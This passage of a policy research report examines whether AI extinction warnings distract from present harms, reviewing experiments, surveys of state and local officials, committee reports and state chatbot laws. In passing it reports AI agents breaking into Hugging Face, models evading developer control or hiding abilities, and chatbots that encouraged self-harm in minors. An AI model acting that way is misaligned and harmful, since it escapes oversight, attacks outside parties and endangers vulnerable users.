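| Existential risks, capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Existential risks, capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks, capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks, capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Immediate risks, capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate risks, capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
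| Immediate risks, likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks, impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks, impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. If they also distracted people from immediate risks, the last seven effects should be negative, but six are positive. Most of those six are too small to distinguish from zero, so there is only weak evidence that extinction warnings *raise* concern about present harms.

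The exception, a drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, fits BMJ's claim about contrast, because people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they happened, but didn't think them any less likely. The third experiment was partly an attempt to repeat this result, but it didn't find the same drop. Its *p*-value implies a true effect between about −0.2 and +0.4, which excludes a drop as large as 0.42. However, the two experiments differed in that half the participants in the second were British, and each person rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate risks, while people in the third rated all of them. With so many tests, chance is also a reasonable explanation for the drop. The contrast claim has less support than it had after two experiments, but it deserves another test.

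In the third experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. This may be partly because the scale stops at 10, so someone who gives mass job losses an 8 can rate extinction only two points higher.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay by a critic of the distraction hypothesis, notes that Hoes called the existential danger "sci-fi doom" when she announced the study. So a wish to defend extinction warnings probably doesn't explain her result.

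### What the experiments leave open

The study's title overstates its evidence. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

Participants read five headlines once and answered soon afterward. *Nature*'s editors were worried about months or years of coverage, which could have a larger effect or make people tired of the subject. Many people in the comparison group had presumably also heard extinction warnings by 2024, so the experiments measure the effect of reading a few more headlines. They can't show what people would have thought if the 2023 statement had never appeared.

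The ratings also measure concern, and a participant could give every danger a 10. But the hypothesis is that present and future harms compete for attention, and the pandemic research suggests that attention can shift while worry stays the same. In the earlier experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to sign a petition for responsible AI development, which is closer to action, but their article concentrates on the ratings. A stricter test would give people a fixed budget to divide between present and future harms, and let them take money from unrelated causes. The researchers could then see where any extra money for preventing extinction came from.

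Finally, the participants were ordinary members of the public, recruited through a website that pays people to take surveys. Buolamwini was talking about legislators and funders. A foundation's board can move millions of dollars after one persuasive meeting, whatever the public thinks, and a committee chair decides which bills get a hearing. (Other researchers have run experiments on legislators themselves.)

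### Where attention and money went

Another test is what happened to attention to present harms once extinction became a popular subject. In 2023 Grunewald checked five kinds of evidence: new policies, online searches, the followings of AI ethics advocates, funding, and parallels with environmental politics. He worked in AI governance and was closer to the people worried about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues rely on his results.

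New policies gave little evidence of distraction. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI (since revoked) covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement, although extinction warnings had been in the news for months. The UK's AI Safety Summit that November looked more like distraction, since three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international meeting naturally focuses on global dangers, just as climate summits focus on warming rather than local air pollution.

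Grunewald also used Google data from January 2022 onward to estimate how interest in existential risk affected searches for 14 topics, including particular harms, advocates and organizations. For ten topics he found no detectable effect. Searches for the linguist Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League rose with interest in existential risk, and searches for "copyright" and "AI ethics" fell. These estimates assume that no hidden factor other than general interest in AI affected both interest in existential risk and searches for the other topics. That is unlikely, and Grunewald called the evidence weak.

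Funding grew for two of the best-known organizations working on present harms. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $440,000 a year, up from about $110,000 a year under a 2021 grant. The Distributed AI Research Institute went from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. Foundations may have planned these grants before that spring's extinction warnings, so the grants are better evidence against an immediate loss of funding than against a gradual one.

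These sums are tiny compared with Open Philanthropy's $336 million. The gap may be unfair, but it is evidence of distraction only if the money would otherwise have gone to present harms. A foundation that funds AI safety because it cares about future generations might otherwise have spent the money on preventing pandemics. Distraction is more plausible when a foundation has already set a fixed AI budget and is choosing which causes to spend it on.

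All this evidence has the same weakness as the newspaper example. ChatGPT made people more interested in everything to do with AI, so attention to present harms could have risen even if extinction warnings kept it from rising further. The figures make it hard to believe that the warnings drew away nearly all attention from present harms. They are much weaker evidence against the possibility that present harms got a tenth less attention than they otherwise would have. They also cover only one year, when the argument over extinction was still new.

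### Testing the premises

Swoboda and colleagues analyzed the argument more systematically. They identified four effects that critics attribute to extinction talk, and asked whether each one is real, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it takes attention from present harms.

For example, extinction warnings are alleged to have increased investment in AI. Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the researchers think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear of extinction. Even if the warnings had brought in some of the money, more investment in AI wouldn't necessarily mean less work on its present harms.

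They similarly doubt that extinction talk explains the influence of tech executives, since tobacco and energy executives have also dominated policy debates, usually by playing risks down. They also find little evidence that companies steer discussion toward the future. When Gemini produced historically inaccurate images in 2024, Google's chief executive called the results unacceptable and the company took the feature offline.

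California Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024, the same year he vetoed SB 1047. Passing SB 53 in 2025 didn't stop the state from also passing SB 243, on companion chatbots. It is harder to tell whether SB 53 kept some other bill from getting a hearing.

Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, so the team included someone with a stake in the answer. The analysis is useful mainly because it shows how many steps critics tend to skip, but it is less convincing as a refutation. Investment has a simpler explanation, but the researchers didn't test it against the alternative, and continued work on present harms doesn't show that those harms received as much attention as they would have otherwise. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example,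 a developer worried about discrimination might put effort into removing biased text from its training data, which someone worried about losing control of AI might consider ineffective.

Their analysis also doesn't fully answer Loi and colleagues, who claim that longtermist reasoning puts extinction ahead of present harms by design. That is a problem only where the people in charge reason this way. Most of the public doesn't seem to. Coleman and colleagues taught people to multiply probabilities by consequences, and it didn't change their priorities. The criticism has more force against a foundation with a longtermist philosophy.

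In any case, someone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility might consider some distraction a fair price for the warnings.

### Whether everyday harms mobilize people better

Campaigners who fear catastrophe may not win much support by talking about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues tested this in their October 2025 survey and found that messages about jobs and children mobilized people most. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the 18 messages at random and chose the ones most and least likely to make them do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative.

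Unlike Hoes and Gilardi's ratings, this method forces people to choose. Existential risk came last overall, but the detailed results vary more than the paper's abstract suggests. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, existential risk came fourth of six.

The survey had no control group, so a low rank doesn't mean that extinction messages have no effect. All 18 messages might have made people more willing to act, or none of them. Choosing a message is also much easier than contacting a representative. In the team's focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

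Each theme also had only three messages, so one badly worded message could lower the average for the whole theme. This happened with mental health, where a message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real did very poorly. The test is therefore better evidence about these particular messages than about every possible way to talk about extinction.

Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, which suggests that people can respond to very large dangers. Such weapons have been used before, and most people have seen pictures of Hiroshima. The researchers make a similar point about *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that affected public opinion when many viewers still remembered the Second World War.

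The team also looked at Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when news coverage of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had used a chatbot, prompted a surge of searches about AI and suicide. The timing matched only once, and searching isn't the same as wanting a law, but the pattern fits the survey result that stories about children get people's attention.

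Most of the researchers are campaigners who want governments to prevent catastrophe, so a result favoring extinction messages would have suited their cause too. But they also promote a strategy of using everyday harms to build support for broader regulation, and their paper moves quickly from ranking messages to arguing for this strategy.

### Whether concern about everyday harms carries over to catastrophe

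That strategy works only if action on everyday harms also helps to prevent catastrophes. Trippenbach and colleagues compare AI to the environment, where worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually merged into one political cause. They suggest that concerns about AI could merge in the same way, but they didn't test this.

Carry-over could happen through public opinion or through the laws themselves. A parent who demands rules for chatbots might come to support rules for frontier models too. Even if the parent doesn't care about frontier models, a law passed to protect children could create inspectors and reporting duties that also help with other dangers.

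How much a law helps depends on which measures it contains. The researchers list several that could reduce both present harms and extinction risk, but warn that campaigns may get no further than shallow ones such as age restrictions.

| Measure | A chatbot that encourages self-harm | A model that evades its developer's control |
|---|---|---|
| Age restrictions | Protect some children | No effect |
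| Tests before release | Help if they cover conversations about suicide | Need different tests, some of them before release is even planned |
| Independent audits | Help | Help if auditors can examine models the company uses internally |
| Whistleblower protection | Helps | Helps |
| Legal liability | Gives companies a reason to prevent harm | Weaker, because damages could exceed everything the company owns |

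Whistleblower protection probably carries over best from present harms to extinction risks, because an employee can report either. Testing carries over less well. A regulator that has learned to check chatbots for dangerous advice to teenagers will have useful staff and legal powers, but it may have nobody who can tell whether a model is hiding its abilities. A legislature might also think it has dealt with AI after passing a popular child-safety law, and the present harm would then have distracted from the extinction risk.

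Some proponents of the distraction hypothesis also believe that work on present concerns can help avert longer-term existential risks, as the Noema essay argues. Loi and colleagues describe how human rights violations could weaken democracies and leave governments unable to cooperate against existential threats. These proponents agree with Trippenbach and colleagues about where to begin, but disagree about how much possible extinction should matter.

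Nobody in this dispute has yet produced good evidence that carry-over happens. Hoes and Gilardi's public data could provide a first check on the public-opinion route, because one of their groups read only about immediate harms before rating existential risks. If that group became more concerned about existential risks than people who read nothing, concern can spread from near dangers to remote ones, at least for a few minutes. It would take a longer study to show that this concern lasts, or that it leads anyone to support a costly safeguard against catastrophe.

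## Studies of how state and local officials think about AI

Officials may respond to warnings about AI differently from the members of the public in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, because they hear from lobbyists and witnesses and can act on only some problems. Researchers have studied American state and local officials through an email experiment, a survey of state legislators, two surveys of local officials, and an analysis of reports by state AI committees.

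This evidence cannot show what legislators think now. The email experiment and the survey of state legislators took place in late 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the surveys of local officials ended in June 2023. The analysis of committee reports appeared in July 2026, but the reports date from 2020 to 2025. All of the data predate July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and gave officials a real example of AI systems attacking an outside company.

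### Stories and expertise in legislators' inboxes

People who work on AI policy often assume that legislators mostly lack technical knowledge, and governments have set up task forces and fellowships to provide it. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested whether expertise is what gets legislators' attention. In late 2021, working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices, roughly one for every state legislator, to invite them to a webinar on AI that December.

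The researchers randomly sent each office one of six versions of an email. Each version contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or only some background on the think tank, and presented AI as a matter of either ethics or economic and technological competition. Schiff and Schiff explain in their account of the experiment that one story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, and another was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China.

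Schiff and Schiff then recorded whether anyone at the office clicked a link for more information, registered for the webinar, or attended it. Compared with the background emails, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories by 34 percent. They treat the two as equally effective. The emails about ethics did as well as the ones about competition for both parties.

These increases are relative, so they would be the same even if most offices had ignored every version of the email. For example, if 10 in every 100 offices had responded to the background emails, a 34 percent increase would mean that about 13 in 100 responded to a story.

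The experiment is still the best evidence of what gets legislators' attention, because the researchers assigned the emails at random and measured what offices did rather than what they said. But clicking on a link takes almost no effort, and a staff member may have done it. Reading about Robert Williams also doesn't require an office to give up time on any other bill. Nor does attention always lead to support. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that stories can undermine state legislators' support for early childcare policies.

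Williams is an identifiable victim and the rivalry with China has none, but the competition emails did as well as the ethical ones, so the result doesn't show that identifiable victims move legislators. Stories may work because they are easier to read than fact sheets, regardless of who is in them. None of the emails was about a catastrophe. In 2021, an advocate would have had to invent a story about AI agents escaping control, but an advocate today could describe the attack on Hugging Face. The same kind of experiment could test whether a story about a hacked company does as well as one about a wrongly arrested man.

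Legislators engaged more with the emails if their legislature had more staff and longer sessions, or if their state had not yet passed laws on AI. This is a problem for low-cost efforts to inform legislators, because those in part-time legislatures with few staff probably need outside information most but are less likely to open the emails.

### What 129 legislative offices said

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a follow-up to the email experiment, a questionnaire sent to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. Staff could answer for their legislator. Responses came from 129 offices in 44 states, a rate of just under 2 percent. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators, and nobody from California or Texas took part.

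Seventy-three percent of respondents said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, rather than something that "will not be too difficult to address". Sixty-five percent wanted to start regulating AI immediately instead of waiting to learn more. The parties didn't differ significantly on either point. Ninety-six percent supported careful management of AI, though politicians would be unlikely to oppose it.

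The parties disagreed more about what to do. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight. The parties also disagreed about some uses of AI. The table gives the share who thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

| Use of AI | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
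| Personalized recommendations, such as on social media | 53% | 48% |
| Predicting crime for the police | 51% | 18% |
| Automating work | 30% | 18% |
| Self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |

The sample had only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so chance could easily explain the 12-point gap on automation. Chance is much less likely to explain the gaps of over 30 points on weapons and policing.

The low response rate is a bigger problem than the small sample, because legislators who worry about AI were probably more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it. If they were three times as likely to answer as their colleagues, the 73 percent in the sample would correspond to about 47 percent of all legislators. Nobody knows the real ratio. The sample resembles the full population in gender, chamber and length of service, but that doesn't show that its members are typical in their concern about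 AI.

The survey also almost entirely measures concern. Jacobson and colleagues did ask about salience, namely how high a priority AI should be for state governments compared with subjects such as healthcare, education and immigration, but they don't report the answers. They also asked legislators which bills they would support from a list. Data privacy came first with 64 percent, followed by requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products with 45 percent. But legislators could choose as many bills as they liked, so they didn't have to set priorities.

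No question in the survey mentioned extinction or losing control of AI. The closest was the question on autonomous weapons, which included a warning of a "reckless arms race". So the survey can't show whether legislators in 2021 dismissed existential risk, worried about it privately or had never thought about it.

### When a danger counts as theoretical

Jacobson and colleagues also studied the debates over four AI regulations that states passed between 2019 and 2022. The Idaho debate shows how legislators can treat even an AI system already in use as a remote problem.

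The Idaho bill concerned software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased. Mark Manweiler, who represented the state's criminal defense lawyers, opposed the bill and thought it would hinder bail reform. He said the existing bail system's unfairness to people without money mattered more than "a theoretical potential problem" with algorithms.

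That argument puts near crises first, but here it was used to set aside algorithmic bias, which people who make the same argument about extinction usually count as a present harm. Whether a danger seems theoretical depends partly on what legislators have already seen. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union later told them about a 2017 lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions. Some legislators who had opposed the bill then became interested, even though the lawsuit had nothing to do with bail, seemingly because it was a precedent from their own state.

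The bill's sponsor, Representative Chaney, also dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias and focused on letting the public inspect how it worked. The legislature passed that version unanimously. Chaney had asked the committee to imagine what criminal justice would be like in 2054, so state legislators do sometimes hear arguments about the distant future. But the American Bail Coalition, a powerful supporter with a more immediate interest, helped draft the bill. It represents bail insurance companies, which lose business when courts release more defendants without bail.

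Two Colorado bills suggest that expert testimony can help too. In 2021, insurance companies opposed a bill on the use of AI in pricing, and civil rights and consumer groups supported it. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. In 2022, six academics supported a bill restricting facial recognition in schools and law enforcement, and it won some Republican votes, including from vocal opponents of the insurance bill.

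The academics' support may be why the facial recognition bill won those votes. In the survey, legislators of both parties on average ranked researchers second out of seven groups to listen to on AI's ethical and social effects. But the bill mainly restricted public agencies, and far fewer business groups opposed it, so it might have won the votes anyway. Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that became law. If academics also testified for bills that failed, their support may matter less than the Colorado case suggests.

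### What local officials expected

County, city and township officials have less power over AI companies than state legislators do. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 of them in 2022 and a separate group of 504 in 2023. They asked what AI would do between 2025 and 2050, and most of the officials expected it to cause harm as well as progress:

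- more surveillance: 83 percent
- more misinformation: 69 percent
- less data security: 64 percent
- more innovation in the United States: 62 percent
- more political polarization: 59 percent
- a higher probability of war between great powers: 56 percent
- weaker American democracy: 53 percent
- better local transportation and infrastructure: 51 percent
- fewer local jobs: 48 percent

War between great powers is the only catastrophe on the list, and more officials expected AI to raise the chance of such a war than expected it to reduce local jobs. The officials don't seem indifferent to remote dangers, but they were judging only the direction of the change, not its size. Someone who thought AI would raise the yearly chance of war from 1 percent to 1.1 percent could give the same answer as someone who thought it would double the chance. About a quarter said they didn't know. Hatz and colleagues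 report no question on extinction or loss of control.

Fifty-seven percent of the officials thought their local government was unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, while about a third thought it was likely. More than half said they wouldn't feel adequately informed if they had to decide now.

OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The share of officials who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall, and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans. The share who expected AI's overall effects up to 2100 to be bad rose from 35 to 55 percent, though that question was part of an experiment, which may have influenced the answers. Their expectations of particular effects before 2050, such as surveillance or job losses, didn't change significantly.

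ChatGPT may not have caused the increase in support for regulation, since much else happened that year and different people answered each survey. But an 18-point change in one year is a good reason not to use these surveys as a guide to officials' views in late 2026, after more than three further years of AI news.

### What state AI committees wrote about

Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI and recommend policies, and analyzed the reports of the 18 that had published one. A committee report comes closer to measuring salience than a survey answer does, because committee members have to decide which subjects to give time and pages to.

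The researchers looked at nine areas, such as health, education and agriculture. For each area, they gave a report 0 points if the committee didn't mention the benefits of AI, 1 if it mentioned them in passing and 2 if it discussed them properly. They scored risks the same way, so across the 18 reports an area could get at most 36 points for each. Government services got 30 for benefits and 21 for risks, and health got 23 and 17. No committee mentioned any risks in agriculture.

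Committees therefore wrote about benefits in more depth than risks, at least within these areas. But many discussed risks such as bias and misinformation without linking them to a particular area, so the scores probably understate how much attention risks received.

To find out which risks the committees considered, the researchers compared the committees' reports with the AI Risk Repository, a database of more than 700 risks drawn from 65 documents, most of them research. They counted every mention of a risk, however brief. The counts of committee reports below are calculated from the researchers' published percentages.

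| Risk | Committee reports that mention it | Repository documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 11 of 18 | 63% |
| AI that works worse for some groups | 9 of 18 | 17% |
| Disinformation and surveillance on a large scale | 9 of 18 | 51% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 8 of 18 | 40% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3 of 18 | 57% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 2 of 18 | 25% |
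| AI pursuing its own goals against human goals or values | 0 of 18 | 48% |

The last row is the closest to loss of control, and no committee mentioned it as a risk. Three committees mentioned something in the category of cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. Even that number may overstate their concern about catastrophe, because a committee that worried only about hackers would count. The difference for dangerous capabilities is small enough that it could be due to chance.

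The comparison is somewhat unfair to the committees, as Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge. The repository's documents are there because they set out to classify AI's risks, so they mention more of them, while a committee might spend most of a short report on training workers. But having less room for risks can't explain the whole pattern, because it should have led committees to mention every risk less often. They mentioned fraud about as often as the researchers did, and much more often mentioned AI that works worse for some groups, so they evidently favored risks that AI systems already pose.

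### Short-sightedness or a reasonable view of the job

An official can leave a danger off the agenda because she doesn't think far ahead, or because she can't do anything about it. The second reason is a good one, even for a danger as large as extinction. The value of working on a danger depends on both how much the work reduces its probability and how bad the outcome would be. A township of 5,000 people can do almost nothing to reduce the probability that a frontier model escapes its developer's control, so its officials can reasonably spend their time on roads instead.

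The survey of local officials fits this explanation fairly well. Most expected AI to do serious harm, and when Hatz and colleagues asked which policies would benefit the country, 72 percent supported regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. But most didn't expect to make decisions about AI themselves.

Several state committees also had narrow assignments. Wisconsin's was a task force on AI and the workforce, Oklahoma's wrote a strategy for state agencies, and South Dakota's had to cover children's internet use as well as AI. Readers would not expect a report on how state agencies should use chatbots to discuss human extinction.

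But most of the reports also left out dangers that are clearly a state's business. State agencies hold tax and health records that hackers want, yet only three of the 18 reports mentioned cyberattacks or anything else in that category. Only three mentioned environmental harm, which includes heavy electricity use, even though states regulate electric utilities and data centers had become an election issue by November 2026. A division of labor with Washington can't explain these omissions. Some committees may have left these subjects to other state bodies, but a committee assigned to study AI could at least have mentioned them.

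Some of the committees did look well ahead when they considered AI's benefits, and they expected the future to be good. New Jersey's committee warned that wider adoption of AI would become harder the longer the state waited. Vermont's committee wanted immediate investment to keep the state at the forefront of a technological revolution, but recommended no new state regulation of AI for the time being.

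That may be partly because of whom the committees consulted. Of the 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's report, 19 came from industry and only three from civic groups. Migineishvili and colleagues think industry had a larger role than community or labor groups in most of the committees. Companies that sell AI have an interest in emphasizing its benefits, and future generations can't take part in the meetings. The researchers also have a stake, since they argue that committees should make more use of their own field, human-computer interaction.

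Legislators also have to think about who re-elects them. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), an article from a research center at New York University, reports that state legislators respond to both their constituents and national politicians when they choose issues, but more strongly to politically engaged partisans in their own states. If few voters name AI as a top issue, a legislator who ignores it is accurately representing their priorities. Some people would say that is her job, while others would say that voters elect representatives partly to deal with issues they don't have time to study themselves, so their silence doesn't justify ignoring AI.

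California's 2023 report, like the other committees' reports, doesn't mention AI pursuing its own goals. Two years later, the state passed SB 53, which covers models that evade their developers' control. California can do much more about that danger than a township or most other states can, because several of the leading AI companies have their headquarters there. Leaving the danger out of a report might therefore be reasonable for a township but could be a serious mistake for California.

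A new survey could help separate the explanations by asking legislators how serious each danger is, which level of government should handle it, and whether they would support a law at that level. Legislators who call loss of control serious, leave it to Congress and support a federal law are dividing responsibility between the states and the federal government. If a legislator leaves it to Congress but wouldn't support a federal law, they may only be looking for a reason not to think about it.

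## What AI laws the US states have introduced and passed

Bills and laws are a more direct record of what states act on than committee reports are, because a legislature can pass a law on a danger that its AI committee never mentioned, as California did with SB 53. Most state AI bills and laws address near dangers, though counting bills exaggerates how much these dangers dominate.

### Totals

States introduced 634 AI bills and enacted 99 AI laws in 2024, and introduced 1,208 bills and enacted 144 laws in 2025, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. In 2026, lawmakers in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026).

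The number of new laws fell even though the number of bills rose. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 AI laws by July 1, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. Only 29 states had passed one, down from 39. Federal pressure may be one reason, since President Trump signed an order in December 2025 that threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of broadband money over their AI laws. But the states that had passed none didn't obviously differ from the others in which party ran them or how much money they stood to lose. Ten of the states that had passed none, including California, were still in session, so the total for the year will be higher.

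Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* found that 81 percent of the AI laws passed in 2025 put no mandate on private AI companies, which left 26 that regulated them directly. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* has a narrower scope, covering 210 bills from 2025 that could affect how private companies develop or use AI, of which about 20 passed. Babwah Brennen's own total for that year is 159 laws. Depending on which count they cite, people can argue that states are smothering the industry or that they have barely started to regulate it.

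### Subjects

The table combines figures from Babwah Brennen, the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), and Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2025). The sources cover different periods and some laws fit two categories, so the rows can't be added up.

| Subject | Bills | Laws |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | About 126 in 37 states (2026, to November) | 14 (2026, to July 1) |
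| Health care | More than 250 in 46 states (first half of 2025) | 27 in 17 states (first half of 2025) |
| Data centers | No comparable count | 37 (2025) and 28 (2026, to July 1) |
| Frontier models | Bills in a handful of states (2026) | 2 (2025) and 1 (2026) |

Chatbots were the most active area of state AI lawmaking in 2026, but chatbot bills were not much more likely to pass than other AI bills. By July, states had passed 14 of more than 100, or at most 14 percent, compared with about 12 percent of all AI bills in 2025 and 11 percent of the health-care bills. Chatbots stand out because so many legislators introduced bills about them. These rates understate how often states succeeded in passing a law, because several bills in one state often compete to become the same law. If the two trackers cover roughly the same bills, more than a third of the states that considered regulating chatbots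 had done so by July.

The National Conference of State Legislatures has a much larger figure. Its database listed 464 bills on chatbot safeguards and AI in health care since 2025, Tulfo and Liu (2026) reported in June in *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*. They write that lawsuits over children's deaths helped spur these bills. That is plausible for the chatbot bills, but Manatt Health's count suggests a large share of the 464 concerned health care. Many health-care bills address different harms, such as insurers using AI to decide which treatments to cover. States as different as Iowa and Washington restricted that practice in 2026.

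Before chatbots, states focused most on deepfakes, Babwah Brennen told Lima-Strong (2025) in *How US States Are Shaping AI Policy*. Their bills included requirements to label deceptive political ads and bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material. These are among the most immediate dangers of AI. Legislators already had laws on campaign advertising and on sharing intimate photographs without consent, so they could extend familiar rules to a new technology. Similarly, AEI's *More than 1000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* reports that the 113 consumer-protection bills of 2025 mostly relied on existing law against unfair or deceptive practices.

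Employment laws have been modest. Connecticut now requires employers to tell workers and applicants when they are dealing with AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI*. In 2026, California legislators advanced a bill to stop employers from relying solely on AI to fire or discipline people. Neither measure would stop a company from replacing its staff with software. In Trippenbach and colleagues' survey, messages about jobs and children mobilized people most, yet only concern about children led to a wave of laws. A harm can evidently be close and frightening without producing much legislation, perhaps because nobody has a popular proposal for dealing with it.

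### Why the counts mislead

By these figures, states passed 14 chatbot laws in half a year and three frontier-model laws in two years. That fits the claim that near dangers get attention first, but part of the gap would exist even if legislators cared equally about near and distant dangers.

A law requiring a doctor to review any AI decision to refuse an insurance claim protects only patients in the state that passes it, so ten states passing it does far more than one. But once one state requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety plan, the same law in nine other states adds very little, because the plans are already public. A legislator who worries about catastrophe may therefore reasonably see no need to repeat what California has already done. For the same reason, the Illinois law matters mainly for what the earlier laws in California and New York lacked. *CCIA Report Illustrates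 Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) describes it as requiring independent audits of certain large developers. Chatbot laws fall somewhere in between, since a company can apply one state's rules to all its users or only to those who live there.

Many bills are also copies. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho that closely followed a new Oregon law. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) cites people who found similar wording in at least ten states. Campaigners also supply texts, such as the Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model law that legislators can introduce as their own and that more than 70 organizations have endorsed. Introducing a copied bill takes little effort, so a large number of them is weaker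 evidence of states' priorities than it seems. Copying distorts the count of laws less, because passing a copied bill still takes committee time and a floor vote.

Legislatures also differ in how freely their members introduce bills. According to AEI, New York considered 76 bills on the five most common AI topics of 2025 and passed relatively few, while Texas considered 41 and passed more than a quarter. Topics popular in New York will therefore look more important in a national count of bills than topics popular in Texas.

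None of this removes the gap entirely. Legislators in 37 states introduced chatbot bills in 2026, even though California and New York had already passed chatbot laws. If another state's law were enough to satisfy legislators, we would expect them to have held back on chatbots too.

### From deaths to statutes

The chatbot laws offer the clearest case in which one can follow a present harm into law.

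| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who used Character.AI's chatbots, dies by suicide |
| February 2024 | Sewell Setzer III dies; his mother sues Character.AI in October |
| January 2025 | Senator Padilla introduces SB 243 in California |
| April 2025 | Adam Raine dies; his parents sue OpenAI in August |
| May 2025 | New York passes a law on AI companions as part of its budget |
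| October 2025 | Governor Newsom signs SB 243 |
| January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect; Character.AI and Google settle several families' lawsuits |
| January–June 2026 | Fourteen states pass laws on companion chatbots or similar products |
| September 2026 | California requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to audits |
| October 2026 | Eight states sue OpenAI; New York bans a dozen "unsafe" features for users under 18 |

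The order of events fits the view that the deaths led to the laws, but the contents of the laws are better evidence. SB 243 requires companies to recognize signs that a user may be suicidal and direct them to help, to disclose that the chatbot isn't human, and to filter out sexual content for minors. New York's 2025 law requires companies to have a protocol for suicidal users and to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a person. These rules match the families' allegations that chatbots drew children into intimate relationships and handled talk of suicide badly, and legislators who were simply uneasy about AI would have had little reason to choose them.

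Some legislators give the same explanation. Lisa Callan, who sponsored a similar law in Washington State, told Tulfo and Liu that "lives are being lost, so we have to act." Padilla told them that the issue had hit close to home after Adam Raine's death. He introduced SB 243 before Raine died, so the death can't be why he wrote it. Axios' *California AI bill advances as moratorium looms* (2025) was already covering the bill's progress in June 2025, before the Raines sued. The death may still have helped the bill through its last votes.

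Juliana Peralta died before either boy, but Colorado didn't pass a chatbot law until 2026. Her family learned what the chatbots had written to her only when the police examined her phone. A death can influence legislators only once someone connects it to a cause. The lawsuits made that connection public, often with the chat logs attached. NPR counted at least 75 suits over harm from chatbots, many involving children. Attorneys general also sued, beginning with Kentucky's case against Character.AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*.

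Legislators in other states could cite the same examples but passed nothing. An Ohio bill would fine developers up to $50,000 per violation if their models encourage self-harm or violence, but in November 2026 it was one of eight bills held in Thad Claggett's committee. Claggett told News 5 Cleveland that none was ready. The Florida House refused to advance a bill with parental controls for companion chatbots, although Setzer had lived in Florida and Governor Ron DeSantis wanted the bill. The House speaker said Trump had made AI a federal matter. Child deaths put chatbots on the agenda in most states, but one committee chair or speaker could still keep a bill from a vote.

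### Colorado's discrimination law

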